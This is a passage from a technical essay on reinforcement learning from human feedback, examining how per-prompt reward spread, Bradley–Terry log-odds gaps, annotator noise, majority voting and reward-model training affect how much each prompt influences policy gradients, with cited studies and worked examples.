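In language models, the gradients of different prompts often have negative inner products. In *GUPO*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients of different prompts within the same batches under GRPO, and the cosine was negative for 262 of 563 pairs (46.5%). They also applied each batch's update and measured the model's performance on a fixed validation set. The batches with the most conflict between gradients tended to improve performance less, and some made it worse.

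If most of the cosines are near zero, the 46.5% share of negative ones is a poor measure of how much the prompts disturb one another. Two unrelated directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular, and their cosine is about as likely to be negative as positive.

*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to expect small cosines. Zhu, Jin and colleagues trained a small reasoning model with GRPO separately on mathematics, science, logic puzzles and programming, and compared the four resulting parameter changes. The average cosine between them was around 0.00001, whereas supervised learning on example answers gave 0.1 or more. Part of their explanation is that the advantages within a group sum to zero, so any component shared by the score functions of all the responses to a prompt cancels out. Only the differences between the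 responses can then interfere with other tasks.

Training on one task did little damage to the others. Of the twelve scores on untrained tasks, ten rose, one stayed the same and one fell by 0.4 points. Mathematics training raised the science score by 7.6 points. Such gains are larger than nearly perpendicular parameter changes would suggest, so the cosine between two finished updates evidently does not capture all of the transfer between tasks.

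Small cosines can still matter in a large batch. If 1,000 prompts have gradients of equal length and an average pairwise cosine of 0.01, then by the formula above a prompt gets about ten times as much improvement from the others as from itself. If its cosine with the others averaged −0.01 instead, the update would make it worse. Whether a prompt improves therefore depends on how well its gradient agrees with the weighted sum of all the gradients, and so on the weights.

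Barakat and colleagues measured this agreement and showed that changing how much each problem counts can reverse it. They studied training that maximizes *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. For a problem solved with probability $p$, the pass@k gradient is the ordinary gradient times $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. The two gradients therefore point in the same direction for any single problem, and the two objectives differ only in how much weight they give each problem.

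One experiment on a language model with 8 billion parameters used 86 hard mathematics problems, with success rates below 10%, and 464 easy ones, with success rates above 85%. The gradients of the hard problems tended to conflict with the average gradient. With equal weights, a step still raised the average success rate because the easy problems dominated the sum. With pass@k weights, the hard problems dominated, and the predicted effect on average success became negative. The experiment excluded all problems of middling difficulty and used gradients for only the final hidden layer, so the test conditions were favourable.

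Their training experiment had neither restriction. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 500 steps to maximize pass@8, in five separate runs. On 500 held-out problems, pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, while the single-attempt success rate fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The cosine between the gradients of the two objectives fell from 0.03 to −0.25 during training.

Leaving rewards unscaled and dividing them by their spread both multiply each prompt's gradient by a positive number, so the same mechanism applies, though the effect is probably smaller. Pass@8 gives a problem that the model solves 10% of the time a weight of about 3.8, and one that it solves 90% of the time a weight of less than a millionth. Reward spreads would seldom differ nearly that much between prompts.

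### Reward scale before language models

Researchers had already encountered the problem of reward scale when training agents to play games. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained one network on 57 Atari video games. The size of an update grows in proportion to the points available, which vary widely between games. The running average they tracked during training exceeded 2,500 in *Crazy Climber* and never went above 15 in *Bowling*. Their method, PopArt, keeps a running mean and standard deviation for each game and uses them to put the updates on a common scale.

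With the games' original scores as rewards, the agent without this correction reached a median of 0.3% of human performance, so it learned essentially nothing on at least half the games. With PopArt, the median was 107.0%. PopArt needed extra outputs for each game, so Hessel and colleagues also trained an agent with these outputs but no rescaling, and it did slightly worse than the original agent.

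This is strong evidence that differences in scale can ruin training on a mixture of tasks. It is weaker evidence for dividing a learned reward by its spread. There is no reason to think a point in *Crazy Climber* is worth the same as a point in *Bowling*, whereas the scale of a learned reward comes from human choices and may mean something. The median also treats all games alike, which favors a method that gives them similar weight. Finally, PopArt uses one scale for a whole game, so it keeps the differences between situations within that game, while own-spread division removes such differences between prompts.

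### Unequal gradients after the spread is gone

Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) found in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* that tasks still had unequal influence when each prompt's advantages were divided by the spread of its own rewards. Differences in reward scale are therefore not the only source of imbalance. They used GRPO, which does this division, to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion. The rewards were verifiable: 0 for a badly formatted answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 1 for a correct one.

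One mixture had four tasks from different fields: competition programming, competition mathematics (the MATH dataset), questions about financial reports (FinQA), and Countdown, in which the model must build a target number from given numbers. The other was entirely mathematical, with MATH, a harder collection called DeepScaleR, and simple arithmetic. Wu and colleagues drew from all tasks in a mixture with equal probability so that larger datasets would not get more weight.

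They then tracked the squared length of each task's average gradient. Sampling noise inflates this estimate, so they split each batch in two and took the inner product of the two halves' gradients, which removes the error on average. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the squared length for programming was up to 15 times that for MATH. In the mathematical mixture, the squared length for arithmetic was up to 33 times that for the other tasks, so the gradient itself was up to about 5.7 times as long.

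Such a difference causes a problem even when the tasks' gradients are perpendicular. Wu and colleagues point out that arithmetic is in effect trained at 5.7 times the learning rate of the other tasks. If a developer lowers the shared learning rate to keep arithmetic stable, the model learns the other tasks more slowly.

The imbalance might be acceptable if the tasks with large gradients had the most to gain. To check, Wu and colleagues compared the average training reward shortly before and after three points in the run. Programming had the largest gradients and some of the smallest gains. Arithmetic improved early, but in the second half of training it gained less than the other tasks while keeping the largest gradient. Dividing by each group's own spread may be part of the reason. In a group with 15 correct answers and one wrong one, this magnifies the advantages about twice as much as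 in an evenly split group, which helps keep the gradients large on a nearly solved task.

The second test gave tasks with longer gradients a larger share of each batch. A formula exaggerated the differences between tasks, and every task kept at least about 10% of the batch, so the shares were not strictly proportional to gradient length. If gradient length were a good guide to room for improvement, this allocation should have raised average test accuracy.

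| Model | Four fields: equal shares | Four fields: shares by gradient | Mathematics: equal shares | Mathematics: shares by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion | 52.37 | 50.46 | 63.33 | 64.20 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 46.62 | 46.12 | 55.60 | 55.20 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 61.97 | 60.48 | 69.67 | 66.00 |

Five of the six averages fell and one rose. Several of the changes are small, and Wu and colleagues give no error bars for them. The largest fall was on the 7-billion-parameter model, where arithmetic accuracy rose from 99.2% to 99.6% while DeepScaleR accuracy dropped from 41.4% to 34.2%. The extra training went to a task the model had almost finished learning. Wu and colleagues claim only that gradient size is an unreliable signal across tasks, not that favouring large gradients is always harmful.

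Gradient size was a better signal within a single task, where gradients and gains tended to shrink together. Wu and colleagues explain the difference with a result from the theory of smooth optimization. Under suitable conditions, the squared gradient divided by the remaining room for improvement lies between two constants that depend on the curvature of the objective. These constants stay roughly the same throughout training on one task, so a shrinking gradient indicates that less remains to be learned. They differ between tasks, so a larger gradient on one task need not mean that more remains to be learned there. Language-model training doesn't strictly meet the conditions, so the result illustrates why the comparison fails but doesn't prove it.

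The rewards in these experiments came from automatic checks, and GRPO had divided out their spread, so the experiments don't show what happens when a learned reward model spreads its scores more widely on some prompts than on others. They do show that equal spread doesn't produce equal gradients, because dividing by the spread doesn't change the other two factors in a gradient's length, $\rho(x)$ and $f(x)$.

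Wu and colleagues tested simpler explanations, but the tasks' average rewards, advantage sizes, and prompt and response lengths did not account for the differences between tasks. Similarity among a task's prompts may play a part. The squared length of a task's average gradient equals the average inner product between its prompts' gradients over all pairs, so thousands of near-identical arithmetic problems could produce a long average gradient, while the gradients of varied competition problems could largely cancel.

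Prompts whose responses all earn the same reward contribute no gradient, so they also shrink their task's average gradient. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) points out that tasks differ widely in how many such prompts they have, which dividing by each prompt's own reward spread can't correct. Discarding these prompts and drawing replacements works when there is only one task, but in a mixture it fills the batch with prompts from the tasks that had fewer to discard.

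## What reward spread measures when the preference model is right

When prompts compete for the same parameters, those with wide reward spreads tend to have more influence. Whether they should depends on what the rewards mean. Suppose the reward model is ideal. People have compared every pair of responses to every prompt as many times as needed, their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the reward model reproduces how often they prefer each response. Real reward models fall short of this because they learn from limited data, often with one majority label per pair, but part of the problem with reward spread remains even in the ideal case.

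### Reward gaps as log-odds

Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the reward gap gives

$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

where $P$ is the share of comparisons that $y_1$ wins. The shares thus fix the scale of each prompt's rewards, though not the constant.

The gap measures how consistently people choose, not how much the choice matters. Two invented comparisons show the difference. In the first, two versions of the converted cake recipe are identical except that one has "flower" where it should have "flour", and 98% of people choose the correct spelling. In the second, two answers to the question about the blood pressure tablet say which symptoms call for a doctor, but one leaves out an important symptom. Because both answers read well and most judges have no medical training, only 65% choose the complete one.

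| | Spelling slip | Missing symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Share choosing the better answer | 98% | 65% |
| Reward gap | 3.89 | 0.62 |
| Reward spread, if the policy gives each answer half the time | 1.95 | 0.31 |
| Gradient, with one logit per prompt | 0.97 | 0.15 |

The trivial prompt gets about six times the gap, and with it six times the spread and six times the gradient.

In practice a good policy rarely misspells "flour", and a prompt's gradient shrinks when the policy is nearly certain what to write. If the policy misspells the word 1% of the time and still omits the symptom half the time, the gradient on the recipe falls to 0.04, about a quarter of the gradient on the tablet question, even though the reward model still penalizes the misspelling more than the omission.

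Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, use a similar pair of mistakes, an obvious spelling error and dangerously wrong health information, and suppose that nearly everyone rejects both. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the two mistakes about the same importance. Log-odds do distinguish a 98% rejection rate from a 99.9% rate, and the higher rate corresponds to a reward gap of 6.9. But at rates that high, the gap may depend mostly on how often tired judges click the wrong button.

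### The case for keeping the spread

A developer who has to choose between two finished models must weigh gains on some prompts against losses on others. Whitfill and Slocum start from such preferences between whole models. They assume that the preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and also independent, which means that mixing both models with a third in the same proportion does not change which one the developer prefers. They show that the developer then ranks models by a sum

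$$U(\pi)=\sum_x\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

for some reward function $r$. The proof borrows a theorem about decisions under uncertainty, with prompts in place of the possible states of the world. The sum has no separate factor for how often a prompt occurs, so here $r$ has to include it.

Whitfill and Slocum also work out how much freedom remains in choosing $r$. Two reward functions rank all models in the same way exactly when

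$$r^{(1)}(x,y)=a\,r^{(2)}(x,y)+b(x),\qquad a>0$$

The constant $b(x)$ may differ between prompts, but the multiplier $a$ must be the same for all of them. Own-spread division uses a different multiplier for each prompt, so in general it favours different models from those the developer prefers.

Their example has three prompts. On one, model A corrects a critical medical error, which is worth 100. Model B is slightly better on the other two, which is worth 0.2 each time. Adding up the values favours A by 100 to 0.4, but counting the prompts each model wins favours B by 2 to 1. Dividing each prompt's rewards by their own spread comes close to counting wins, as it did with the cautious and brief styles.

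The best argument for leaving rewards unscaled applies when the preference model is right. If its rewards are utilities comparable across prompts, a wide spread means that a lot depends on which of its current answers the policy gives. Equalizing the spreads discards that information, which matters when shared parameters force a compromise between prompts. Such compromises seem to happen. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples while training a model with direct preference optimization (DPO), and 27% of them ended with a higher loss than at the start. That is a large share, though some of these examples may have doubtful labels and not be real sacrifices.

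The argument covers Bradley–Terry rewards only if those rewards equal the utilities times a factor that is the same for every prompt. That requires the noise in people's choices to be the same size on every prompt.

### Utility divided by noise

To see where the condition comes from, give a size to the random Gumbel error that leads to the Bradley–Terry model. Let $u(x,y)$ be the utility of a response, and suppose that a judge perceives

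$$u(x,y)+\lambda(x)\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a fresh standard draw for each response and $\lambda(x)$ is the noise scale of the prompt. Then $y_1$ wins when the difference between the two random draws, $\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_1$, is smaller than $(u(x,y_1)-u(x,y_2))/\lambda(x)$. The difference between two independent Gumbel draws has a logistic distribution, which gives

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{u(x,y_1)-u(x,y_2)}{\lambda(x)}\right)$$

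This is the Bradley–Terry model with a reward gap of

$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=\frac{u(x,y_1)-u(x,y_2)}{\lambda(x)}$$

If $\lambda$ is the same for all prompts, the rewards are utilities times $1/\lambda$, and their sum ranks models correctly. If $\lambda$ varies, each prompt has its own multiplier, and the expected-utility argument no longer justifies adding up the raw rewards.

More comparisons can't settle which of these is the case. The 65% on the tablet question could come from a utility difference of 0.62 with a noise scale of 1, or from a difference of 62 with a noise scale of 100. Both predict the same share in every comparison. Lecture slides on choice modelling, such as Transport and Mobility Laboratory's *Multinomial logit*, set the scale to 1 by convention, with a warning that a quantity nobody can identify may still exist. Whatever the utility difference, choices approach an even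 split as the noise grows, and everyone chooses the better response as the noise vanishes.

Noise probably varies across prompts. A reader spots "flower" in a recipe at a glance, but needs time and knowledge to notice a missing symptom. Differences in taste also count as noise in this model. If 65% of readers always prefer one ending to the story of the bear and the seal, and 35% always prefer the other, the reward gap is 0.62, the same as if every reader chose the first ending 65% of the time.

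*Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (Allison, 1999) describes the same problem in a study of promotions among 301 male and 177 female biochemists who were assistant professors. Each additional article appeared to raise the odds of promotion by about 8% for men and 4% for women, as if men got twice the credit for the same work. But a logit coefficient equals the underlying effect divided by the scale of everything the researcher hasn't measured. If unmeasured circumstances mattered more in women's careers, as Allison thought plausible for that period, all the coefficients for women would be smaller even if their articles counted for as much as men's.

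Allison then fitted a model with the same effects for both sexes but different amounts of noise. The estimated standard deviation of the noise was 26% lower for men, and the model's fit was not significantly worse than with separate coefficients for each sex ($p=0.13$). The data can't identify a model in which both the effects and the noise differ freely. Market researchers face the same difficulty when they compare groups of customers, since a group that chooses more erratically will look less sensitive to price.

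Allison's remedy is to assume that at least one effect is the same in both groups. The ratio of its two coefficients then gives the ratio of the noise scales. A developer could try this with prompts by putting a spelling slip into an answer to the tablet question as well. Suppose readers concentrating on the medicine often overlook it, so only 55% choose the clean version, a gap of 0.20. On that prompt, the missing symptom lowers utility about three times as much as a slip. If a slip lowers utility by the same amount on both prompts, the missing symptom also lowers it three times as much as the slip in the recipe, whereas the raw gaps suggest a sixth as much. The correction depends on that assumption, which the comparisons can't supply and which may be wrong, since a spelling slip may well reduce trust more in a medical answer than in a recipe.

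The noise scale also strengthens a negative result. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always select the developer's preferred model if its data contain only which response is better in each pair. In the proof, two developers agree about the better response on every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter more. Their data are identical, so any algorithm gives both of them the same model, which is wrong for one of them. The proof assumes that the better response wins every time. When it doesn't, choice frequencies still don't supply the missing information if noise can vary between prompts. One developer could have larger utility differences on medical prompts than the other, but the same choice frequencies on every pair, because more noise on those prompts offsets the larger differences.

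### Whether people choose more consistently when they care more

Reward gaps could still be useful if people tend to choose more consistently when a difference matters more to them. The noise in their choices would still vary, but not enough to hide the differences in utility, and prompts with a wider reward spread would on average be more important.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked annotators how strongly they preferred one response to another. Three to five people judged most pairs, rating one response slightly better, better or much better. Their answers fit well with the 0-to-4 helpfulness scores they had given each response beforehand. When annotators rated one response much better, the scores differed by three or four points in 93.4% of cases. When they rated it slightly better, the most common difference was one point. Annotators were therefore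 consistent with their own earlier ratings, but this doesn't show that either judgement measures importance. Different annotators agreed only moderately about the direction and strength of preferences until Wang and colleagues removed outlying answers and pairs with too much disagreement.

They then trained reward models with a loss that multiplies the usual Bradley–Terry loss by the stated strength $m$, which is 1, 2 or 3:

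$$-m\,\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, this model scored 92.7, compared with 91.5 for the model trained with the ordinary loss. Wang and colleagues suggest that the scaled loss is less sensitive to annotation errors because errors are more common among slight preferences. They argue that it is fairly clear when one answer is much better, but they give no measurements to support this. If they are right, people make fewer errors on strong preferences and so choose more consistently, which means that consistency partly depends on the strength of the preference.

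The better score isn't evidence that the resulting gaps measure strength of preference. If every vote on a pair has the same strength, $m$ multiplies the whole loss for that pair, and with unlimited comparisons the best gap is still the log-odds. The weight helps a model with limited data and capacity fit the clearer comparisons, but it changes the best gap only when voters on the two sides report different strengths. For example, if the 65% who choose the complete list of symptoms call it much better and the other 35% call theirs slightly better, the gap rises from 0.62 to 1.72, which is still less than half the gap for the spelling slip.

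Wang and colleagues also tried a loss that ties the gap more directly to the stated strength by subtracting $m$ from the gap inside the logistic function. This model scored 91.5 on RewardBench, no better than the ordinary model trained from the same starting point. But RewardBench checks only the order of two answers, so it would not show whether the sizes of the gaps had improved.

Other signs of preference strength are easier to collect. People often decide faster when they have a strong preference, but some annotators are faster than others and long answers take longer to read. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares response times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those by the same annotator. Within each group, it ranks comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to put a larger gap between the two answers' rewards when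 the choice was faster. It uses only the order, so it doesn't assume that a two-second choice indicates the same strength of preference for every annotator. With a single comparison in each group, the method reduces to ordinary Bradley–Terry training.

On synthetic data, the method matched ordinary training while using 61–83% of the comparisons. Kaufmann and colleagues knew the true utilities, so they could also check the size of the gaps. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training recovered some of the differences in strength, and their method recovered more. But the simulated annotators differed in speed, not in how noisily they chose, so ordinary training's success at recovering strength depends on the equal noise built into the simulation.

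The results on human data were mixed. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, which has 5,323 prompts and four annotations per comparison, and tested the reward models on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark.

| Sign of strength | How they compared it | Result on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | within annotators and groups of similar length | poor |
| Stated strength (slight or clear) | within annotators | 0.6 points above ordinary training, not significant |
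| Agreement among the four annotations | across all comparisons | 3.0 points above ordinary training |

The model also needed about 30% fewer pairs to match ordinary training when agreement was the signal. Kaufmann and colleagues think response time may have failed because annotators had to write justifications and fill in other fields, which lengthened the times for reasons unrelated to preference.

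Agreement, the one signal that clearly helped, is a rough estimate of choice frequency. A four-to-none vote suggests a larger log-odds than a three-to-one vote. The gain shows that a reward model learns more from frequencies than from one label per pair, but not that frequencies reflect how important a choice is. Kaufmann and colleagues also ranked agreement across all comparisons together, so a four-to-none vote about spelling counted the same as one about medicine. Benchmark accuracy can't show whether that is justified.

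Whitfill and Slocum tried to measure how strongly people prefer a response separately from how often they choose it. They asked five annotators per comparison how much they would pay, out of a fixed budget, to replace one response with another, and collected amounts for more than 25,000 pairs. In one experiment, two models differed on only three prompts, so the same annotators could say which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on plain choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on the amounts led to a model at least as good as the alternative 91.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for plain choices.

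This is good evidence that people have preferences across prompts that plain choices don't capture. It is weaker evidence against log-odds, because the comparison method had only one choice per prompt rather than a frequency. The plain choices also did fairly well, perhaps because with three prompts people usually prefer the model that wins on more of them.

Whitfill and Slocum make two further arguments against the Bradley–Terry scale. The first is that the amounts violate the Bradley–Terry model because their distribution is more peaked than a logistic distribution and has thinner tails. But the model specifies the noise in judging a single pair, not how strengths vary over thousands of pairs. The second, more convincing argument is that a model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% lower mean squared error than a model trained on choices, although part of this advantage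 may come from having learned the units.

In a full training run on the human data, using the annotators' strength of preference as well as their choices changed what the model learned. The share of correct preferences rose from 44.8% to 47.2% on pairs where an AI judge considered one response substantively better, but fell from 66.7% to 55.6% on pairs that differed in style. Training on choices alone therefore gave style more weight relative to substance than the annotators' own valuations would.

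### Strength of preference and stakes

Even a perfect measure of how strongly people prefer one answer to another need not match the stakes of the prompt, because it depends on which two answers are compared. Two sound answers to the tablet question that differ only in tone should have a small reward gap, however dangerous a bad answer would be. That small gap is right for training, since the policy gains little by switching from one sound answer to the other. The danger should appear in the gap between a sound answer and a harmful one, which widens the spread only while the policy still gives both.

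A strong preference can also occur where little is at stake. In one of Whitfill and Slocum's examples of a high willingness to pay, someone asks for common data structures in programming. One response explains arrays, linked lists and stacks, and the other is the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". Any annotator would pay a lot of an imaginary budget to avoid the error message, because it is useless. But the person who asked can see that and ask again. A missing symptom is more dangerous partly because nobody notices the omission.

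The judges can value only what they notice, and they usually don't bear the consequences. Most of the contractors who read about the double dose will not know which omission could put the father in hospital, and none of them will have to look after him if it does. A user's own preference doesn't cover the effects on other people either. For example, a student may strongly prefer the more cutting of two replies to a professor, even if it hurts the professor.

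Asking for amounts of money also brings back the problem of scale. The money is imaginary, and some people spend it more freely than others, so Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's amounts by that annotator's standard deviation. They justify this with their theorem that multiplying rewards by a constant changes nothing. But the theorem requires the same constant for all rewards, and this procedure uses a different one for each annotator. If all annotators judge a similar mixture of prompts, the division mostly removes differences in how freely they spend. If one annotator judges mainly medical answers and another mainly recipes, it also removes part of the difference in importance that the amounts were meant to capture, just as own-spread division does with prompts.

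## How training the reward model distorts the spread

Developers usually have only one judgement per pair of responses, or a handful that they reduce to one, whereas an ideal reward model would need many. The size of a reward gap therefore depends partly on decisions the annotators didn't make, such as when to stop training.

### Gaps without a limit

Suppose one annotator compares the two versions of the cake recipe and picks the one that spells "flour" correctly. The loss for this pair is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap in favour of the chosen version. The loss is 0.127 at a gap of 2, 0.018 at 4 and 0.002 at 6. It keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap is best. The reward model fits this single choice best by predicting that 100% of annotators would make it, and since the gap is the log-odds of that prediction, it would have to be infinite.

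How wide the gap becomes in practice depends on how long training lasts. If the gap could move independently of everything else, each step would widen it in proportion to $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, the probability that the model still gives to the wrong choice. The time needed to go from 0 to $\Delta$ would be

$$t=\Delta+e^{\Delta}-1$$

where one unit of time is again one step at a learning rate of 1. A gap of 2 takes about 8 units, a gap of 4 takes 58 and a gap of 6 takes 408. A developer who trains seven times as long therefore gets a gap of 4 instead of 2, although the loss falls by only 0.11.

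Regularization makes the gap $\Delta$ that minimizes the loss finite. With a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\Delta^2$ added to the loss, this gap is 3.4 for $\lambda=0.01$ and 5.2 for $\lambda=0.001$. Its size therefore depends on the developer's choice of $\lambda$, even though the annotator made the same choice in both cases.

The best defence of the usual practice of labelling each pair once is that a reward model can still approximate log-odds by pooling pairs it treats as alike. Suppose the training data contain 100 pairs of stories in which the only difference the model can detect is that one story has a happy ending, and the happy ending wins 70 times. If the model gives all 100 pairs the same reward gap, the gap that best fits the labels is $\ln(70/30)=0.85$.

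Pooling stops working if the network trains long enough to memorize individual pairs, because it can then widen each gap separately. Even without memorization, the result depends on which pairs the network treats as alike. For example, when an obvious mistake decides every comparison of converted recipes, no dissenting labels limit the gap. The reward gap on a prompt therefore depends on how many similar pairs the data contain and how easily the network recognizes the deciding feature, neither of which has much to do with the stakes.

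Chance also affects how a reward model ranks responses. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) retrained small reward models with the same configuration and found that two such models disagreed on the order of 15–19% of pairs of responses to the same prompt. Most of these pairs probably had small reward gaps, but for each of them, the direction in which the policy learns depends on which reward model the developer uses.

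### What a majority vote does to the gap

Suppose four people compare the two answers to the tablet question, and three prefer the one with the complete list of symptoms. If the developers keep all four labels, the average loss is

$$-\tfrac34\log\sigma(\Delta)-\tfrac14\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

which is smallest when $\sigma(\Delta)=3/4$, at a gap of $\ln 3=1.10$. The loss there is 0.56, and at a gap of 4 it is 1.02, because the dissenting label penalizes excessive confidence. A majority vote discards the dissenting label. What remains is the loss for a single label, which has no best gap.

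Pooling similar pairs keeps the gap finite even with majority votes, but voting still widens it. Suppose five people judge each of many pairs like the one with the missing symptom, and each has a 65% chance of choosing the better answer. The majority chooses it 76% of the time, so the single gap that best fits all the pairs rises from 0.62 to 1.18. For the spelling slip, which 98% of people notice, the majority is right more than 99.99% of the time, and the gap rises from 3.89 to about 9.5. Voting therefore increases the slip's gap from six times the missing symptom's to eight times.

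Voting removes labelling errors, which helps a developer who only needs to know which response is better. But it is a disadvantage when the size of the reward gap determines how much the policy learns from a prompt.

Keeping every label doesn't recover the log-odds of a single pair when there are few annotators. If 90% of people prefer one response, the correct reward gap is 2.20, but no split of four votes gives that value. All four annotators will choose that response about 66% of the time, which again puts no upper limit on the gap, and a three-to-one vote gives 1.10.

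### Reward gaps on disputed comparisons

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines how reward models treat comparisons on which annotators disagree. It uses two datasets that consist mostly of requests from real users: MultiPref, which Kaufmann and colleagues also used, and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, annotators marked a significant preference, a slight preference or a tie for each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response in about 12,000 pairs on a five-point scale. Zhang and colleagues counted a one-point difference between the two scores in a pair as a slight preference and a larger difference as significant.

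A pair counted as disputed if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless all of them reported a tie or only a slight preference. Disputed pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The HelpSteer2 figure includes pairs that the published dataset omits because the annotators disagreed too much.

Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the disputed pairs to find the causes, allowing more than one per pair. Length was a factor in 38% of the disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, formatting in 20% and 32%, and errors in a response in only 14% and 24%. In one pair, the two answers to the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift are 356 and 53 words long. More careful annotators wouldn't settle such a dispute, since some people want a list of considerations and others want a short reply.

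To see how reward models handle these pairs, the researchers trained Bradley–Terry reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using either majority labels or every annotator's label. They also tested Skywork, a public reward model with 27 billion parameters. For 500 held-out pairs from each dataset, they measured the probability each reward model gave to whichever response it scored higher, which can't be below 0.5.

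| Reward model | Test data | Annotators agree on a preference | Annotators agree on a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | MultiPref | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Majority labels | MultiPref | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| All labels | MultiPref | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Majority labels | HelpSteer2 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| All labels | HelpSteer2 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

An agreed preference here means that no annotator rejected the majority's choice, and an agreed tie means that most annotators saw no winner. The probability for a tie should be close to 0.5. Skywork's 0.76 on agreed ties corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.15, and its 0.84 on agreed preferences corresponds to about 1.66. The conversion is rough because the probabilities are averages, but it suggests that Skywork's reward gaps are about 70% as wide between responses people consider equal as between responses people can clearly rank. A policy trained on Skywork's rewards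 would therefore learn to favour some responses over others that most people find just as good.

The clearest figures on disputed pairs come from a model that learned to predict the HelpSteer2 scores directly, without the Bradley–Terry formula. With majority-style combined labels, its average gap was 1.57 on agreed preferences, 0.86 on agreed ties, and 1.22 on all disputed pairs. On pairs where some annotators significantly preferred one response and others the opposite, the average gap was 1.34. That is 85% of the gap on agreed preferences, although opposing scores should largely cancel in an average and leave a small gap. Zhang and colleagues report that Bradley–Terry models also give disputed pairs gaps similar to those for agreed preferences.

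Training on every label narrowed the gaps but didn't make them a better guide to agreement. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small gap could identify a sharply disputed pair, using AUROC, a measure on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On MultiPref, the Bradley–Terry model scored 0.458 with majority labels and 0.438 with all labels, and every reward model that gives one number per response scored below 0.5. These scores may be misleadingly low if the agreed pairs in the test included ties, because the ties' small gaps would have lowered them. The regression model's lower average gap on disputed pairs suggests that this happened.

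The limit of $\ln 3$ applies to a pair whose votes are in the training data. On a new pair, the network has to predict from the text alone that people would disagree. Zhang and colleagues showed that this is partly possible. They used the full distribution of annotators' labels to train models that predict both a mean and a variance for each response's reward. These models identified disputed pairs with scores of 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and they predicted preferences as accurately as the ordinary models. The text therefore contains some information about disagreement, but the size of the gap in an ordinary reward model doesn't reflect it.

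Replacing the reward model with a language model that judges pairs of responses doesn't solve the problem. On MultiPref, such a judge picked a winner in 73.1% of the pairs where annotators agreed on the better response and 73.8% of the pairs where they disagreed. So if readers disagree about the story of the bear and the seal because some like long stories and others like short ones, a wide reward spread on that prompt isn't evidence that the reward model has found a reliable difference in quality.

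### A separate scale for each comparison

Hong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, tried to make reward gaps reflect the strength of preferences better. They observe that the ordinary loss becomes very flat at large gaps, which makes it hard for a reward model to learn that two responses differ greatly. Their loss gives each pair its own scale $\tau$:

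$$\min_{\tau_0\le\tau\le\tau_{\max}}\Big[-\tau\log\sigma\Big(\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\tau}\Big)+\rho\,\tau\Big]$$

The developer sets $\rho$ and the two limits for all pairs, and the training procedure finds the best $\tau$ for each pair. If $\tau$ is fixed at 1, the loss equals the ordinary loss plus a constant.

Hong and colleagues work out that when a known share $P$ of people prefer the first response, the best gap is $\tau\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$. Here $\tau$ takes its lowest value if people are divided and its highest value if they mostly agree. It switches between the two where the entropy of the choice, $-P\ln P-(1-P)\ln(1-P)$, equals $-\rho$.

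With $\rho=-0.5$ and the limits of 0.1 and 5 that Hong and colleagues use in an illustration, the switch comes at about 80% agreement. The gap for the missing symptom, on which 65% agree, shrinks from 0.62 to 0.06, while the gap for the spelling slip, on which 98% agree, grows from 3.89 to 19.5. The spelling gap was six times as wide as the symptom gap under the ordinary loss and is now more than 300 times as wide. A developer who cares only about reliability may want this, but it also gives far more weight to mistakes that are easy to spot.

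The method acts differently on a pair with only one label. With the same settings, the minimization gives a best $\tau$ equal to the gap divided by about 1.39 when the gap is between 0.14 and 6.9. The slope of the loss stays at 0.2 across this range, whereas the slope of the ordinary loss drops from 0.47 to 0.001 as the gap grows. Training therefore keeps widening gaps that the ordinary loss would leave almost unchanged. In this range, $\tau$ depends on how far apart the reward model has already put the two responses, not on any direct report of how strongly the annotator preferred one.

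Hong and colleagues report that their loss led to better policies in simulated robot control and in text generation with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. With their loss, choosing a reward model by its accuracy at predicting preferences also led to reasonably good policies, though this method often failed with the ordinary loss. In the text experiments they applied their loss to DPO, which has no separate reward model, so those results don't show how the wider gaps would divide a policy gradient among prompts.

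### Reward models trained on different responses

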